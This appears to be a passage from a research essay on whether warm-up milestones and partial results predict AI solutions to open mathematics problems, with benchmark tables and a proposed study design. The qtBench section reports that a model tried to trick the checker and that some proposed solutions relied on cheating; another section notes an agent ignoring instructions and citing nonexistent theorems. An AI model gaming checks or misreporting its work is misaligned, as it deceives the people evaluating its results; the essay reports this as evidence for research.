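On another problem, the verifier gave a correct early signal. David Roe had asked for an explicit description, by generators and relations, of the absolute Galois group of the 2-adic numbers. This group records the symmetries of all polynomial equations over that number system. Mathematicians already had such a description for the p-adic numbers for every odd prime p, so the known special cases covered every prime except 2.

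On 9 June Roe obtained an answer from Claude Fable 5 that the verifier accepted. On 24 June David Turturean submitted another, from GPT-5.5 Pro. In July, Epoch AI's *A Presentation of the Absolute Galois Group of ℚ₂* described both answers as likely correct, but explained that for this problem the verifier's evidence is not a proof. Roe and Turturean have since written up a solution.

This milestone gave a correct indication, but very late, because a solver who passes it already has a complete candidate answer and lacks only the proof. Passing a warm-up could signal a full solution much earlier, but it is weaker evidence that one will follow.

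### M23, the Hadamard matrix and the question of credit

Mathematicians already had strong partial results on the M23 problem. Its warm-up asks for a polynomial whose symmetry group is the related group M22, and such polynomials are well known. M23 and M22 are two of the 26 sporadic groups, the finite simple groups that belong to no infinite family. Huang, Jackson and colleagues report in *The Mathieu Group M23 Is a Galois Group over Q* that mathematicians showed between 1984 and 1989 that the other 25 sporadic groups are Galois groups over Q.

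At that pace the last group would have taken about three months, but it took until 2026. A standard method from the 1980s starts from three classes of group elements that fit together in essentially one way, called a rigid triple. Huang and colleagues used a triple that is not rigid and constructed the polynomial with a numerical algorithm. A score of 25 out of 26 gave every group equal weight, even though the usual methods had not worked for the remaining one.

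The solution to M23 also shows that the outcome of a forecast can be as hard to define as the milestone. Epoch AI marked M23 as solved by humans, partly because one author wrote that the human collaborators had clearly made some of the most important decisions.

The problem of finding a Hadamard matrix of size 668, by contrast, was provisionally recorded as solved by AI. *New Hadamard matrices* (2026) reports that Levent Alpöge had announced this matrix on X, along with others that filled every remaining gap up to size 2,000. He credited the results to "weekend fun" with two other people and Claude.

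With so few solved problems, relabelling just one could reverse the result of a test. Suppose AI had solved 2 of 10 problems with a passed warm-up and 1 of 4 with a failed one. The rates would be 20% and 25%, so AI would seem less likely to solve a problem if it had passed the warm-up. Relabelling one more problem in the first group as solved would raise that group's rate to 30%.

Testing whether the warm-ups predict full solutions properly requires a pass or fail result for every problem, including those still open. The pilot's problem pages showed the early attempts, but Epoch AI no longer displays the failed attempts. Of the four solved problems described here, only the hypergraph problem has a warm-up result that is still easy to find. That result was a fail, and the problem was later solved.

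### Solutions and partial results in OpenProblemBench

OpenProblemBench provides much more data, though all of it comes from one period. The table shows the average verdicts of its four model evaluators. The third column gives the partial results they rated nontrivial or breakthrough.

| System | Judged solved | Nontrivial or breakthrough | Rank on solutions | Rank on partial results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
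| GPT-6 Astra | 14.0% | 70.4% | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.0% | 56.1% | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 6.7% | 66.8% | 3 | 3 |
| Kimi-K3 | 6.1% | 68.0% | 4 | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 5.5% | 57.3% | 5 | 5 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 3.7% | 60.1% | 6 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 2.4% | 25.9% | 7 | 7 |

Spearman's rank correlation measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. With n systems and a difference d between each system's two ranks, it is

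ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

GPT-5.6 Sol's ranks differ by 4, and Kimi-K3's and GLM-5.3-Flash's differ by 2 each, so Σd² = 16 + 4 + 4 = 24 and ρ = 1 − 144/336 ≈ 0.57. Two unrelated rankings of seven systems would agree at least this well about one time in ten.

The agreement comes entirely from the systems at the two ends of the table, Astra and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The correlation over the other five is −0.2. Partial results can therefore separate a very strong system from a very weak one, but here they did not help rank the five in between.

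Part of this could be an artefact, because solved submissions don't count as partial, which lowers a good solver's partial score. But if we leave out the solved submissions and rank the seven systems by the share of the rest that were nontrivial or better, the order stays the same. GPT-5.6 Sol still comes sixth, at about 60%.

These figures compare systems with one another, so they do not show whether a partial result on a problem makes a solution to it more likely.

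### Two runs on the same 82 problems

Qwen3.8-Max's two offline runs in *OpenProblemBench*, one in the coding tool OpenCode and one in Claude Code, come closer to answering that question. GLM-5.3 judged both. We can use each run to predict the other by checking how often problems with a given rating in one run were solved in the other. The table combines the counts from both directions.

| Rating in one run | Number of submissions | Solved in the other run |
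|---|---|---|
| Solved | 12 | 8 |
| Breakthrough | 10 | 4 |
| Nontrivial | 117 | 0 |
| Trivial or unsolved | 25 | 0 |

A breakthrough in one run was a good sign, since the other run solved the problem in 4 of 10 cases. Nontrivial results were no better a sign than trivial ones, because the other run never solved the problem in either case. Most of the credit on the scale is at the nontrivial level, so a scheme that gave half marks for every nontrivial result would mainly be counting results that, in this comparison, never occurred alongside a solution in the other run.

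The comparison is limited because it covers one system and one judge, and the second run did not build on the first. GLM-5.3 may also have labeled similar arguments inconsistently, some as breakthroughs and others as solutions.

The type of problem may also explain some of the pattern. All four problems that moved between "breakthrough" and "solved" come from physics. With Qwen3.8-Max as the judge, Astra solved 8 of the 36 physics problems but only 1 of the 46 mathematics problems, and no other system solved any mathematics problems. *OpenProblemBench* attributes this difference to the selection of problems, which favoured broad, long-standing conjectures in mathematics and extensions of specific constructions in physics. If physics problems produce both more breakthroughs and more solutions, the two will correlate across the whole list even if breakthroughs don't predict solutions within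 either subject.

Qwen3.8-Max in Claude Code produced more partial results with web access than offline, but it solved five problems each time. Only two problems were solved both times, so even a full solution was a weak predictor of success in the next run.

### Three lemmas proved and one to go

The agent that resolved nine of 353 Erdős statements shows the same difficulty within a single attempt. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes how the agent works. A language model writes a proof plan in Lean, leaving gaps for unproved lemmas, and a second program, AlphaProof, tries to fill the gaps. Other models compare the unfinished plans for plausibility, clarity and novelty, and the agent uses the resulting ratings as a form of partial credit when deciding which plans to develop.

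One example is Problem 125, which concerns the sums formed by adding a number whose base-3 digits are only 0 and 1 to a number whose base-4 digits are only 0 and 1. The problem asks whether these sums have positive lower density, which roughly means that they make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to N once N is large. The agent had proved three of its four lemmas, but the last one stated the answer to the whole problem, that the lower density is zero. The agent broke this lemma into smaller parts, and AlphaProof then proved everything that remained.

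When this attempt had proved three of its four lemmas, it looked much like the ones that failed. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated plans for a random sample of unsolved problems. The agent had often put the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the problem, even when explicitly told not to. Other plans relied on supposedly known theorems that did not exist.

To judge how well "three out of four" predicts a full solution, we would need to know how often successful attempts passed through this state and how often failed ones ended in it. These are the two rates in the invented example at the start of this section. Tsoukalas and colleagues describe the failures but give neither rate. They could calculate both from their logs, since the agent made up to 3,000 rounds of attempts on each problem.

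### Counts from fixed lists

Fixed lists at least show how often solutions arrive.

| List | Who was solving | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős statements in Lean | Tsoukalas and colleagues' agent | 9 of 353 | 2.5% |
| Conjectures about integer sequences | The same agent | 44 of 492 | 8.9% |
| Frozen set from *Formal Conjectures* | Anyone, since the list was fixed | 17 of 100 | 17% |
| FrontierMath Erdős | GPT-6 Astra, in the September test | 2 of 68 | 2.9% |
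| FrontierMath Erdős | Anyone, by 29 October 2026 | 17 of 68 | 25% |

Three statements in the frozen set had already been settled, and 14 of the remaining 97 now have new solutions. In the first tests, which had modest budgets, Gemini 3.1 Pro, AlphaProof and the combined agent AlphaProof Nexus solved none of the 100.

*Formal Conjectures* also tested these systems on 100 companion statements, half of them research results with known proofs and the rest textbook facts and simpler checks. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 22% in a single response, AlphaProof proved between 43% and 49% depending on how long it searched, and a development version of AlphaProof Nexus proved 66%. Despite these differences on the easier statements, all three systems scored zero on the open problems. The same order might have appeared there with larger budgets, since AlphaProof Nexus did solve open problems elsewhere.

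### When there are no partial answers to score

Some open problems offer very little partial progress to score. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (Cainelli, Iraci and colleagues, 2026) presents qtBench, a set of 29 open problems in which the goal is to find a simple rule that explains the coefficients of certain polynomials.

One solved example involves paths that cross a square grid by going up or right and never drop below the diagonal. A 3-by-3 grid has five such paths, and the matching polynomial is 1 + 2q + q² + q³. The rule is to count the whole squares between the path and the diagonal. One path has no squares, two have one, one has two and one has three, which gives the coefficients 1, 2, 1 and 1. The same rule works for every size of grid.

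A rule should not get credit just for matching the first few polynomials, because anyone can match them by sorting the paths into groups of the right sizes and giving each group a number, without explaining anything. Cainelli and colleagues therefore require short programs, test them against the data and have an AI judge look for artificial rules of this kind. They regard a rule that only approximates the data as no contribution.

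Given two hours per problem, GPT-6 Astra produced no answer that passed both the tests and the judge. Its reasoning logs show that it often decided a problem was too hard and tried to trick the checker instead. A rising test score could therefore mean that the system had stopped looking for a solution.

OpenAI's unreleased models proposed solutions to 21 of the 29 problems, and Cainelli and colleagues consider 10 of these genuine. At least four of the 21 relied on some form of cheating. The mathematicians are still assessing one of the most important proposals, a rule that would explain why a well-known family of polynomials stays the same when its two variables are swapped. Human mathematicians had already published many partial results on that problem. The public model's score of zero on the whole list did not predict that the unreleased models would solve a third of the problems.

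### Problems with and without earlier progress

Nobody appears to have done the count needed to tell whether AI systems more often solved problems on which mathematicians had already made progress. The available evidence is mixed.

Some problems had partial results before they were solved. The description of Galois groups for odd primes came before the one for the prime 2. Several papers had studied Problem 12 before the agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues settled two of its parts. OpenAI's agents had an Euler result to work from when they reached their Navier–Stokes proof. OpenAI has not said how often success on an easier problem failed to lead to a solution of the harder one.

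Other evidence suggests that earlier progress is unnecessary. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents AI solutions to ten problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. Because OpenAI chose these ten after solving them, they show only that AI can solve some stalled problems, not that it solves them more often than others. The agent of Tsoukalas and colleagues also solved conjectures about integer sequences at about 3.5 times the rate of Erdős problems, although the latter have generally received more attention.

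Partial results show that mathematicians have methods that work on at least part of a problem, but also that people have worked on it and failed to finish. An obscure conjecture may have no partial results because nobody has tried it, and the first serious attempt may solve it. A simple comparison of problems with and without partial results would mix these effects, and might even show that problems with partial results are less likely to be solved.

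### A study that could settle it

A useful study would have to begin before anyone knew which problems would be solved.

1. **Fix the list.** The researchers choose a few hundred open problems and publish the exact wording with a date.
2. **Record the history.** Mathematicians who do not know the later outcomes list each problem's restricted cases, bounds and reductions. They also note its age, its field and roughly how many papers address it.
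3. **Run the milestones.** Several AI systems attempt the same milestones and the full problems, with the same budget and several attempts each. The researchers publish the failures too.
4. **Wait.** After a year, they record every full solution, who or what produced it, and which problems later systems actually attempted.
5. **Compare like with like.** They compare solution rates after a pass and after a fail for the same system, among problems of the same field and similar prior attention.

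Step 4 has to include the attempts, since a problem can stay open only because nobody ran a strong system on it. OpenAI's release of 6 October settled many problems at once, but OpenAI chose the 4,000 problems it tried. The researchers would also have to avoid counting dozens of solutions from one model on one day as independent tests. Epoch AI expects some of its own problems to have no solution that a verifier could accept, and a system can pass a warm-up on such a problem even though it cannot solve the rest.

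The study would also have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between solution rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

problems. If 20% of the problems with a passed milestone are later solved, against 10% of the others, this comes to 196 in each group. For rates of 10% and 5% it is 431, or 862 problems in total.

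The 50 problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems are far too few for either comparison. With two groups of 25, a test would reliably detect only a very strong milestone, such as one that raises the solution rate from 10% to above 40%. The 652 problems that Adamczewski and Bloom counted as open in August would have been enough for the first comparison but not the second. *Formal Conjectures* has 1,642 open statements, enough for both. The solved variants listed beside some of them could serve as milestones.
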